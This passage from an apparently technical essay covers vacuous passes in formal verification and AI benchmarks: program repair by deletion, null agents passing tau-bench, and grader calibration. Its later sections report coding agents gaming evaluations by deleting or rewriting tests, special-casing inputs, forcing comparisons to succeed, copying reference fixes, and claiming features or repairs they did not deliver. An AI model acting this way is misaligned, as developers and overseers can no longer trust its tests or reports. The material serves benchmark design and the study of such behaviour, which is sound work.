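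The fixed length of the episodes makes it possible to guarantee the result of learning from samples. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an algorithm can offer this guarantee when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide the formula. No algorithm can offer it for formulas about an unlimited future.

Engineers can get more evidence from the same number of runs by choosing starting conditions that make the trigger occur, as the transmission study recommends. For example, an agent that starts on the act square faces the reset clause immediately. These runs test the response, but they can't be used to estimate the vacuity score, which depends on how often the policy meets the trigger from its ordinary starting point.

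## Programs that pass with the required code missing

A vacuity check changes the specification and leaves the system alone. Engineers can also keep the specification, alter or remove part of the system, and check whether the system still passes. If it does, the specification may not constrain that part. Developers of automated software repair encountered this problem early because their tools accepted any program that passed the tests, and these programs often lacked code that people wanted.

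### Repairs that delete the feature

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by trial and error. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) explains how it works. The user supplies a faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and tests that already pass and represent behaviour to preserve. GenProg creates random patches, each a list of edits. An edit deletes a statement, replaces it with another statement from the same program, or inserts a statement from that program. GenProg scores each patch by the tests the patched program passes, recombines and mutates the best patches, and stops when a patched program passes every test.

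One example is nullhttpd, a small web server that an attacker can crash with a malformed POST request, which browsers use to submit data. One test sends this request and checks that the server is still running. If a patch makes the request-handling function return immediately, the server passes this test but no longer answers requests. A second test that fetches a page rules this patch out. But Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, recalled that an early experiment on nullhttpd used only five tests of ordinary behaviour, and GenProg's repair removed support for POST requests altogether. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair.

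Weimer's talk has two more examples. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair was to output an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. In the other example, GenProg produced a program that interfered with the check rather than only exploiting it. The tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the program deleted the file and output nothing. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, the test function then gave all the other candidates perfect scores too.

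Weimer suggested asking whether an empty program, or one that always crashes, could pass a given test. Both could pass a test that only checks that a particular error message is absent from the output.

### How often repairs only deleted code

These cases alone do not show how often the tool failed. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) then ran the patched programs and examined the results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch *plausible* if the program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if the patch removed the defect.

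Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible. GenProg had accepted most of the others because the test scripts for two programs did not properly check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the exit code was 0. Conference slides by Qi and colleagues include an accepted patch for PHP that reduced the whole program to a call that exits with code 0.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, made either by removing one statement or block or by inserting one `return` or `exit`. Only five patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

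Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a repair tool that only deletes functionality. Kali ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the bug and works through the top 500. It tries making an `if` condition always true or always false, then inserting a `return` before the statement, then removing the statement. The comparison below includes two other repair tools, RSRepair and AE.

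| Tool | Bugs considered | Reported as fixed | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the more complex tools. It also correctly fixed both bugs that GenProg had correctly fixed, so deleting code is sometimes the right repair.

Usually, though, deleting the code was not a correct fix. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so a patch could delete the feature and still pass every test. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

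More tests had helped with nullhttpd, but they did not help GenProg fix the bugs it had patched incorrectly. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg on those bugs again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests can reject wrong patches, but the tool must still be able to construct a correct one. A later repair tool, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could construct only three of those patches.

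GenProg's developers have since defended some of the deletions. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a patch for the directory server OpenLDAP that removed a faulty loop and so limited the server to request tags up to 127. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the limit makes no difference in practice.

### A library that the tests never use

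Unlike GenProg, which could only rearrange existing code, today's coding agents can write a missing feature, but the tests may pass without using the new code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a React data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI as a library of reusable components for Angular, another web framework. They used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

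A suite of 222 tests compared the table's behaviour with the original, for example by clicking a column header and checking that the rows changed order. The tests ran in a browser, so the agent had to build a working demo page for its library. The original table passed all 222, so a faithful copy could too.

Each model worked three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. Under the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. Under the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results but not their code, and its instructions described the tests as a development aid and "not the goal". The third condition also let the agent run the tests but dropped that warning and some other guidance.

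Ma and colleagues then checked whether each library implemented four parts (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) and whether the demo used each one. The last two columns count parts out of twelve, four in each of three runs.

| Tests during the work | Model | Scores out of 222 | In the library but unused | Missing from the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 165–189 | 0 | 0 |
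| None | GPT | 148–173 | 0 | 0 |
| Available, with warning | Claude | 222 in all runs | 0 | 0 |
| Available, with warning | GPT | 161, 221, 222 | 6 | 0 |
| Available, no warning | Claude | 222 in all runs | 3 | 1 |
| Available, no warning | GPT | 221–222 | 3 | 7 |

Agents without access to the tests wrote real but incomplete libraries. When agents had access, scores were nearly perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the demo contained its own copy of at least one part. In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it wrote a real library. In another run, the agent reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. One agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

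To confirm that the unused parts had no effect on the score, Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant library method with one that does nothing and ran that part's tests again. This is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes a component to see what depends on it. In all twelve cases the score stayed the same. They did the same to three parts that the demo did use:

| Part of the library | Does the demo use it? | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
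|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, GPT | no | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Resizing, Claude | yes | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Navigation, Claude | yes | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |
| Navigation, GPT | yes | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

The two resizing rows come from runs that both scored 222. The demo's table did sort and resize, so the tests were not vacuous as checks on the demo. But GPT's pass was vacuous as evidence about the library, because the result was the same with the library's resizing disabled. The eight missing parts had no code to disable, so catching them requires an existence obligation for each part of the library.

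The study covers 18 runs of one task, and Ma and colleagues do not establish how common the behaviour is elsewhere. They do rule out ambiguity in the task as an explanation, because the instructions in every run explicitly specified reusable building blocks and not a demo.

A grader could avoid the problem by supplying its own demo that calls the library. Ma and colleagues did this for the agents that had no tests, because those agents had built no demo for the tests to run on. But each library had a different interface, so they had to write 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code per run. If the task had fixed the whole interface in advance, one demo might have worked for every run.

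*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in its own benchmark, ReviveBench. One task is to write a program that simulates fluid flow, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow numerically. The task description included exact formulas for the flows to be simulated. A 134-line program with no grid evaluated these formulas and reported zero for the divergence, which measures whether fluid appears or disappears where it should not. After the researchers changed only the name of one output key, the program received full marks. The grader had accepted the reported divergence without recalculating it from the program's output.

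The three strongest models had written real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines. But a program without a solver could score just as well, so Liu and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that the scores were evidence that a model could write one.

### Coverage: altering the system

Formal verification has a systematic version of the ablation. In software testing, *coverage* usually means the share of a program's code that the tests execute. This measure is of little use in model checking, because the model checker may visit every reachable state whether or not the state matters to the specification. Researchers including Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi developed a different measure. According to *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, by Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman, the most common coverage metrics for model checking involve making small changes to the system and checking whether it still satisfies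 the specification.

Take a model M that satisfies a formula φ, a signal q and a state s. Let M with q flipped in s be a copy of M in which q has the opposite value in that one state. The state s is *covered* for q if

$$M \models \varphi \quad\text{and}\quad M_{s,q} \not\models \varphi,$$

where $M_{s,q}$ is the altered copy. The coverage for q is the share of reachable states that are covered.

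The working chip from the section on hardware rules has three states: idle, request and answer. It satisfies AG(request → AX ack), which requires an acknowledgement one step after every request. If we flip ack in each state in turn, we get:

| State | Effect of flipping ack | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (idle) | an acknowledgement appears while the chip is idle | holds |
| s₁ (request arrives) | an acknowledgement appears too early | holds |
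| s₂ (chip answers) | the acknowledgement disappears | fails |

Only one state in three is covered, because the rule does not forbid acknowledgements that nobody requested. This is why the chip with its acknowledgement line stuck at 1 also satisfied it. If the designer adds

$$AG(\neg request \rightarrow AX\,\neg ack),$$

which forbids an acknowledgement one step after a state without a request, the working chip still passes, and now all three flips break the specification. The chip with the stuck line fails.

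The original rule is not vacuous on the working chip, so a specification can pass a vacuity check and still have low coverage. The documentation for Certora, a verification tool, similarly describes the tool's own vacuity check as useful but not a good measure of coverage.

### Why vacuity and coverage are the same operation

In *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006), Kupferman argues that the same analysis can find vacuous properties and missing ones. In *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (2008), Kupferman, Li and Seshia treat both checks as *mutations*, which are deliberate changes to the specification when checking for vacuous properties and to the circuit when checking for missing ones.

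A signal that occurs once in a formula shows the connection. Suppose we replace q in the formula with a new signal x, which is true in exactly the states of some set X. Alternatively, we can leave the formula alone and change the model so that q itself is true in exactly those states. The verdict is the same:

$$M_{x=X} \models \varphi[q \leftarrow x] \iff M_{q=X} \models \varphi.$$

A formula's truth depends only on the values of its signals and on which state can follow which. Giving q new values therefore has the same effect on the verdict as replacing q in the formula with another signal that has those values. So if no replacement for q in the formula changes the verdict, no change to q's values in the model changes it either, and vice versa.

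A vacuity check tries the hardest change, making q false in every state or true in every state, while a coverage check flips q in one state at a time. If q has no effect on the formula, no state is covered for q. On the chip with its request line tied to zero, for example, flipping ack in the only reachable state leaves the rule true, so coverage is zero. The vacuity check also finds that ack has no effect.

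*Mutation testing* applies the same idea to ordinary programs. A tool, or less often an engineer, makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a deleted statement, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is *killed* if any test fails and *survives* if all the tests pass. Ball and Kupferman point out that early work on coverage in model checking took the idea from mutation testing.

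| Check | Altered | Unchanged | If the result is still a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | a part of the specification | the system | that part has no effect on the verdict |
| Coverage in model checking | a part of the model | the formula | the formula may not constrain that part |
| Mutation testing | a statement in the program | the tests | the tests may not check that statement |

### A five-line example

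This Python function sorts a list:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    result = []
    for x in xs:
        insort(result, x)
    return result
```

`insort`, from Python's standard library, inserts a value into a sorted list and keeps the list in order. Suppose a test runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks only that the output is in order. We can make four mutants and then strengthen the test twice, first by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, and then by adding [2, 1, 2] as a second input.

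| Version of the program | In order | In order, same items | Both checks, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | passes | passes |
| Line 5 returns an empty list | passes | fails | fails |
| Line 4 adds x at the end | fails | fails | fails |
| Line 4 skips values already in the list | passes | passes | fails |
| Line 4 inserts x before equal values, not after | passes | passes | passes |

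The three versions of the test kill one, two and three of the four mutants, respectively. Line coverage would not improve, because a single run on [3, 1, 2] already executes every line of the original.

A vacuity check can also expose the first mutant, which is the sorter that GenProg produced. The order check requires that if an item has another after it, the first is no greater than the second. Replacing "the first is no greater than the second" with false turns the check into "no item has another after it". The original program's output, [1, 2, 3], fails this new check, but the mutant's empty list passes, so the mutant had passed the order check vacuously.

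The vacuity check, however, only works once someone has submitted the bad program, whereas mutation testing starts from a good program and can reveal the weak test beforehand. It can also find weaknesses unrelated to vacuity. For example, a function that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes the order check non-vacuously but is just as useless, and it would survive as a mutant of the original.

Running the tests again for every mutant takes time, and repeating a formal proof can take much longer. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a tool that avoids most of this extra time for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The tool gets from the solver a list of the statements used in the proof, much as the shortcut for vacuity in bounded model checking does. In one example, a binary search has no requirement on its result, so the verifier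 only has to prove that the program never reads outside the array. The proof needs the line that calculates the middle position, but it would still succeed if the function returned something else. As in bounded model checking, the solver's proof may use more than it needs, so the tool can miss an uncovered statement.

### Mutants that should survive

No test can kill the last mutant in the sorting example, because putting a repeated 2 before the existing 2 instead of after it produces an identical list. Such a mutant is *equivalent* to the original, and its survival is no evidence of how good the tests are. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so people have to examine at least some of the survivors.

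Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which roughly 30% of random changes to source code did not harm the program's observed behaviour. They add that some changes alter how a program runs but leave its results correct, and researchers have used such changes to make programs faster or more energy-efficient.

Mutants can also survive because the system is deliberately redundant. Suppose a chip sends every acknowledgement twice in case the first is lost, and the rule requires only that an acknowledgement eventually follows each request. Removing either acknowledgement leaves the rule true, so no state is covered for ack, even though removing both breaks the rule. Changing several parts at once would reveal this dependence, as it did for the light and the buzzer that both responded to an open door, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

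Engineers want a fault-tolerant circuit to keep satisfying its specification when a hardware fault occurs, and such a fault is also a mutation, as Kupferman, Li and Seshia observe. A test run cannot distinguish a backup component from a library that the demo ignores, because every test still passes when either is disabled. In Ma and colleagues' study, the distinction came from the task description, which required the library.

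## A benchmark passed by an agent that does nothing

Ma and colleagues disabled one part of a library at a time. An engineer can also remove an agent's entire contribution by running a *null agent*, which takes no action or returns an empty answer. If the null agent passes a task, passing it does not show that an agent did any work.

The best-known case is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents released by the company Sierra in 2024. In the airline tasks, the agent receives a written policy, which includes rules such as a ban on changing basic economy tickets, and tools to look up, book, change and cancel reservations. A second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the grader compares the airline's database with a target state set by the task's author. In some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text. Grading the final state lets agents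 reach the right result through different sequences of actions.

### Why inaction passes

Let D₀ be the database at the start, D₁ the database at the end, D* the target state and R the set of required texts, which may be empty. Then

$$\text{pass} \iff D_1 = D^{*} \;\land\; \text{every text in } R \text{ appears in the agent's replies}.$$

A null agent leaves the database unchanged, so D₁ = D₀, and writes nothing. It therefore passes exactly when D* = D₀ and R is empty.

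Both conditions hold in many tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal changes nothing in the database, and this task requires no text, so an agent that never replies also passes.

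Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens, and also tried a "spamming" agent that outputs all the data. The original release has 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, so the percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% (19 tasks) | 6.0% (7 tasks) |
| Outputs all the data | 40% (20 tasks) | 9.6% (11 tasks) |

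An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing.

The null agent compares even better with other agents on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt scores 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and about 6% for k = 4. The null agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% for every k.

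On Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline*, 13 of the 26 entries score below the null agent's 38%. These agents may still be useful, since an agent can handle many legitimate requests and lose points by granting refunds it should refuse. The top score, 56%, is also hard to interpret. The top agent passed 28 of the 50 tasks, but the null agent passes 19, so the top agent solved between 9 and 28 of the 31 tasks that the null agent fails.

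### When doing nothing is the correct outcome

Rejecting any run that leaves the database unchanged, the obvious fix, would fail every agent that correctly refuses. The target state is right, and comparing the database against it catches an agent that wrongly grants the refund, because that agent changes the database. The grader enforces a prohibition, like the rule against touching decorations in OfficeWorld, and an agent can obey a prohibition by doing nothing.

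Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can go wrong. It lacks *task validity* if an agent can solve a task without the ability the task is meant to measure, and it lacks *outcome validity* if the grader's verdict does not match whether the agent solved the task. They present the null agent's 38% as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without any knowledge of ticket rules. But in their detailed assessment they attribute it to outcome checks, and on their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they give τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Both descriptions are defensible. If the task is only to leave the ticket alone, the null agent solved it and the task is too easy. If the task is to handle the customer's request, the null agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it.

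On the second reading, the grader lacks evidence that the agent consulted the policy and refused for the right reason. Four agents that all leave the database unchanged show how much evidence it would need:

| Agent | Looks up the ticket | Explains the refusal | Would refund a refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replies | no | no | no |
| Refuses every request at once | no | yes | no |
| Looks up every ticket, then refuses | yes | yes | no |
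| Applies the policy | yes | yes | yes |

The log of tool calls is the evidence for the first column, and the conversation is the evidence for the second. The third column requires a second task that is identical except that the ticket is refundable. An agent that passes both tasks has changed its behaviour in response to the ticket, which is what the policy requires. τ-bench also contains requests that the agent should grant, so an agent that refuses everything can't score well overall, but it could still get a perfect score on the impossible requests.

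The project page recommends measuring an agent's process as well as its outcome, but a grader that demands a particular lookup may reject an agent that found the same information another way. Checking an agent's reasons is harder still. In *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair faulty live software, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) decided not to grade whether agents identified the cause of a fault, because checks for fixed text patterns proved brittle and they considered a grading rubric too subjective.

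An agent's report is also weak evidence that a repair worked. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one task in which a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault resolved, each time after a test had briefly succeeded. The grader accepted these reports as diagnoses, and the agent failed only the grader's checks on the running system.

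### What the revisions changed

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, and the original repository is now marked as outdated. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools and a program assembles the tasks from small verifiable components. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes a τ²-bench airline or retail task only if the final database is correct and the agent has communicated all the essential information, such as policy details or flight times.

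The communication check rejects a silent agent only if the task lists something the agent must say. If the refund task requires the agent to explain that the ticket is non-refundable, a silent agent fails. The original grader could already require text, but the refund task listed none, so a silent agent passed.

Other revisions corrected the tasks. τ³-bench includes what Sierra calls community-driven fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The "clean" airline set on Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and excludes those with problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictions of the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Such corrections make scores more accurate, but they don't necessarily stop a null agent from passing tasks, since the refund task's answer key was already correct. Anyone who uses a revised version can check it by running a null agent on it,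 at almost no cost.

### Calibrating a grader from both sides

The general remedy is to test every grader on two agents with known results before using it to evaluate others. The null agent should fail, and a *reference solution*, known to be good, should pass. If both pass, the grader doesn't require the work. If both fail, the task may be impossible or the grader too strict. Like an interesting witness, the reference run shows that the requirement can be met by doing the work. A reference solution alone would not have exposed the flaw in the refund task, because a correct refusal passes.

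In their checklist for benchmark developers, Zhu and colleagues ask for both an automatic solver and the scores of trivial agents. They assessed ten benchmarks and gave only GAIA, a test of general assistants, credit for reporting a trivial agent, which was a search engine. They also found that a null agent passes 4.4% of the tasks in WebArena, where agents use websites. Some WebArena questions have the answer "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

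Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn the null half into a rule for metrics. Let f be a metric, a∅ the null agent and a_ref a reference agent. They allow f as a headline metric only if

$$f(a_{\varnothing}) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{ref}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The null agent must score at least ε below the reference agent. Automatic optimization, such as prompt tuning, is also forbidden against any metric that fails this rule.

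They adopted the rule after finding that their own measurements were misleading. Their agent translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and one metric compared the printed output of the original and the translation. It gave two empty outputs a similarity of 1.0, by the same convention that makes "all tests pass" true of an empty suite. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty translation scored perfectly on those 11. An empty translation outscored the real agent on every headline metric the team had published by then.

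However, the rule's result depends on which reference agent is used. On the τ-bench airline tasks, the metric fails with a reference agent that scores 35%, because the null agent scores 38%. With one that scores 56%, the metric passes with a margin of up to 18 percentage points, although the same 19 tasks still reward doing nothing. Applying the check to each task separately avoids this, because a high score on one task can't hide a fault in another.

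Two recent benchmarks report results for a null agent, which does nothing. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates tasks for agents that manage purchasing and manufacturing in a business software system. Each task's instruction, starting database, reference solution and grader all come from a single formal description, so they are less likely to disagree. On all 300 tasks, the null agent scored zero and the reference solution received full reward.

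The zeros are informative because the grader gives partial credit for satisfied constraints. An agent that places no orders breaks no supplier rule, so a poorly designed scoring scheme could give it credit for every such rule. Rana and Ivanov also flag any run that satisfies all the constraints at a better value than the solver's proven optimum, which can happen only if the formal description or the grader has a fault.

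Fu and colleagues repeat both calibration runs, the scripted repair and the null agent, in every experiment to detect grader drift. The scripted repair scored 1.0 and the null agent 0.0 on all 20 Incident-Arena tasks. Fu and colleagues compared Incident-Arena with twelve other benchmarks on incidents and operations and found none that stated that each task must pass both runs, although some may run the check without saying so.

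Incident-Arena avoids τ-bench's difficulty because every task starts with a broken system, so doing nothing is never correct. However, this means it can't test whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone. ORCA-bench includes 195 cases with no fault to test this. The null agent's final state is correct by design in these cases, so a developer who wants it to fail has to require something more, such as a report of the agent's investigation.

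### What a null agent misses

A grader that fails agents for doing nothing can still pass them for doing something irrelevant. The spamming agent passed one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the null agent, because those tasks required text that appeared somewhere in the data. Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and draws conclusions from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database log, not whether the database executed it. A null agent fails this check, but an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

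The database migration had a similar problem. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the tables and functions mentioned in its body exist, so an agent could get broken statements accepted by wrapping them in a function. Grynets and colleagues found that about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing for this reason. Rejecting empty files would not have helped, since the wrapped statements are not empty. Developers can add other trivial agents to the calibration, such as one that outputs everything, but each tests for only one shortcut.

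The null agent also misses graders that go wrong only when the work is partly empty. Suppose a task has two faults and the grader checks only one. The null agent fails and the full repair passes, so the grader looks well calibrated, but an agent that repairs only the checked fault passes too. Incident-Arena has twelve tasks with several faults, and the agents' runs provide a test of this:

| Share of the reference repair that the agent carried out | Runs | Passed |
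|---|---|---|
| All of it | 964 | 53% |
| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

These graders evidently reject most partial repairs. The 15 that passed do not prove a flaw, because an agent may have found a different repair that works.

A developer can look for the same weakness before any agent runs by deleting one step of the reference solution at a time and grading what remains. This is mutation testing applied to the reference solution. If a shortened solution still passes, either the deleted step was unnecessary or the grader doesn't check its effect.

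All these checks calibrate the grader as its developer wrote it. If an agent can edit the grader or its tests during the task, the calibration no longer applies to the version that grades the agent.

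## Coding agents that change or remove the tests

Developers usually keep tests in the same repository as the code, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cite a developer whose coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. One complaint doesn't show how often agents tamper with tests, and in an ordinary benchmark a pass achieved by tampering looks the same as a legitimate one. Zhong and colleagues therefore built tasks that agents can pass only by cheating.

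### Tests that contradict the task

They started from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench consists of short programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

- A *one-off* change alters the expected result of a single test. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test demands 5.
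- A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the suite demands both 4 and 5 for the same input.

Agents can read and edit the tests, but their instructions tell them not to edit the tests and to follow the task description where it conflicts with the tests. An agent can pass only by breaking one of these instructions, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a cheat. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

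On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time and o3 cheated 39%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70% of the time, Opus 4.1 54% and Sonnet 4 48%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

These results come from the strictest of four prompts. All four forbade editing the tests, but only the strictest told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of conflicting tasks under a looser prompt and 54% under the strictest.

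Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a human reduced cheating more there. GPT-5's cheating rate on the same tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Part of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to come from a set-up that kept returning failed work to the agent.

### Broken test files in the benchmark

Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the reference fix and on the unrepaired program, and kept a task only if both failed. With a normal grader, the reference solution should pass.

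Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, later found that the alteration had broken some of the test files. Some did not compile, some used an undefined name, and some lacked a file that the original tests supplied. These faults affected 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, but only one task in each version of the LiveCodeBench set.

A test file that does not compile fails on every program, including both programs in the quality check. The check accepted these tasks vacuously, because its result did not depend on the contradiction the alteration was meant to introduce. A better check for one-off tasks would require the reference fix to pass every test except the altered one.

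The broken files make the published rates less precise. Without the 54 one-off tasks, GPT-5's 76% could be anywhere from about 72% to about 90%, depending on how many of those tasks it passed. The contest problems are almost unaffected.

### Models of 2026

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
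|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Every pass came from *special-casing*, meaning the program returned the wrong answer the altered test required for its input and followed the task description for all other inputs. This also explains the zeros, since a special case cannot return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

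Adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced cheating by Sonnet 5.5. On the same 60 one-off tasks, it cheated 22 times without the sentence, 8 times when told of an AI reviewer, 6 times when told of a human reviewer, and once when told not to special-case tests. Honest passes on the unaltered tasks barely changed. When asked for a final report, the agent named the special case in all 55 cheats across the baseline runs and the runs with the AI-reviewer notice. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of theirs before being asked.

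Newer models have also been able to pass ordinary benchmarks by looking up the answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited passes on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks. They confirmed cheating on 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The most common method was to find the reference solution in the project's version history. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, found that nine agents tried to find an existing fix at rates from 0% to 68%. A copied fix may well repair the bug, so such a pass can be good evidence that the program works while revealing little about the agent's ability.

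### Which of these passes are vacuous?

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheats they observed into four kinds. Agents edited the tests, special-cased inputs, kept a hidden record so that the same input gave different results on different calls, or made comparisons succeed whatever the value. The test edits are worth dividing further, because removing a test and rewriting it have different effects.

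| What the agent does | Is the pass vacuous? | Does a required test change? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or skips a test | yes, for the behaviour that test covered | yes |
| Rewrites a test's expected result | no, the test still checks the program, against a different value | yes |
| Makes comparisons succeed for any value | yes | no |
| Special-cases inputs or counts calls | no | no |

A deleted or skipped test would "pass" for any program. Special-casing, like the prime-number function that handled only its test inputs, is different because every test still compares a real output with the expected one. Making every comparison succeed is vacuous even though the test file is intact, because the code being tested then decides the result of each comparison.

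How often each kind occurs depends heavily on the models and the tasks. The table below adds results from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which gave agents editable test files and contest problems that were mostly solvable.

| Cheats observed | Edited the tests | Left the tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder | over 79% | under 21% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 and o3 | 14% to 58% | 42% to 86% |
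| Gabor and colleagues, three coding agents | 1 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Ghosh, Claude 5.5 models (final files only) | 0 of 55 | 55 of 55 |

The figures from Zhong and colleagues are for conflicting SWE-bench tasks. For GPT-5 and o3, they report only that each of the four kinds made up more than 14% of cheats, and the ranges follow from that. On one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased inputs, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder still mostly edited the tests. Ghosh's row includes only edits that remained at the end. In at least one of the 55 runs, the agent edited a test, restored it, and then passed with a special case.

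The share of vacuous passes is harder to determine, because Zhong and colleagues do not separate deleted tests from rewritten ones. In one of their examples, the agent reversed an assertion that it considered wrong, which is not vacuous. For GPT-5 and o3, the vacuous share is between 14% and 72%. Universal comparisons, which are vacuous, account for more than 14%, and the two non-vacuous kinds that leave the tests unchanged account for more than 28%. In Ghosh's study, the vacuous share is zero.

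Gabor and colleagues count deletions separately. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in five runs, but each time its program was correct and had already passed. They attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own temporary files, and do not count them as cheating. A developer who expected to keep the tests would still object.

### A condition on what must stay unchanged

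Let T₁ be the set of tests in the repository when the agent finishes. The usual requirement is

$$\forall t\,(t \in T_1 \rightarrow t \text{ passes}).$$

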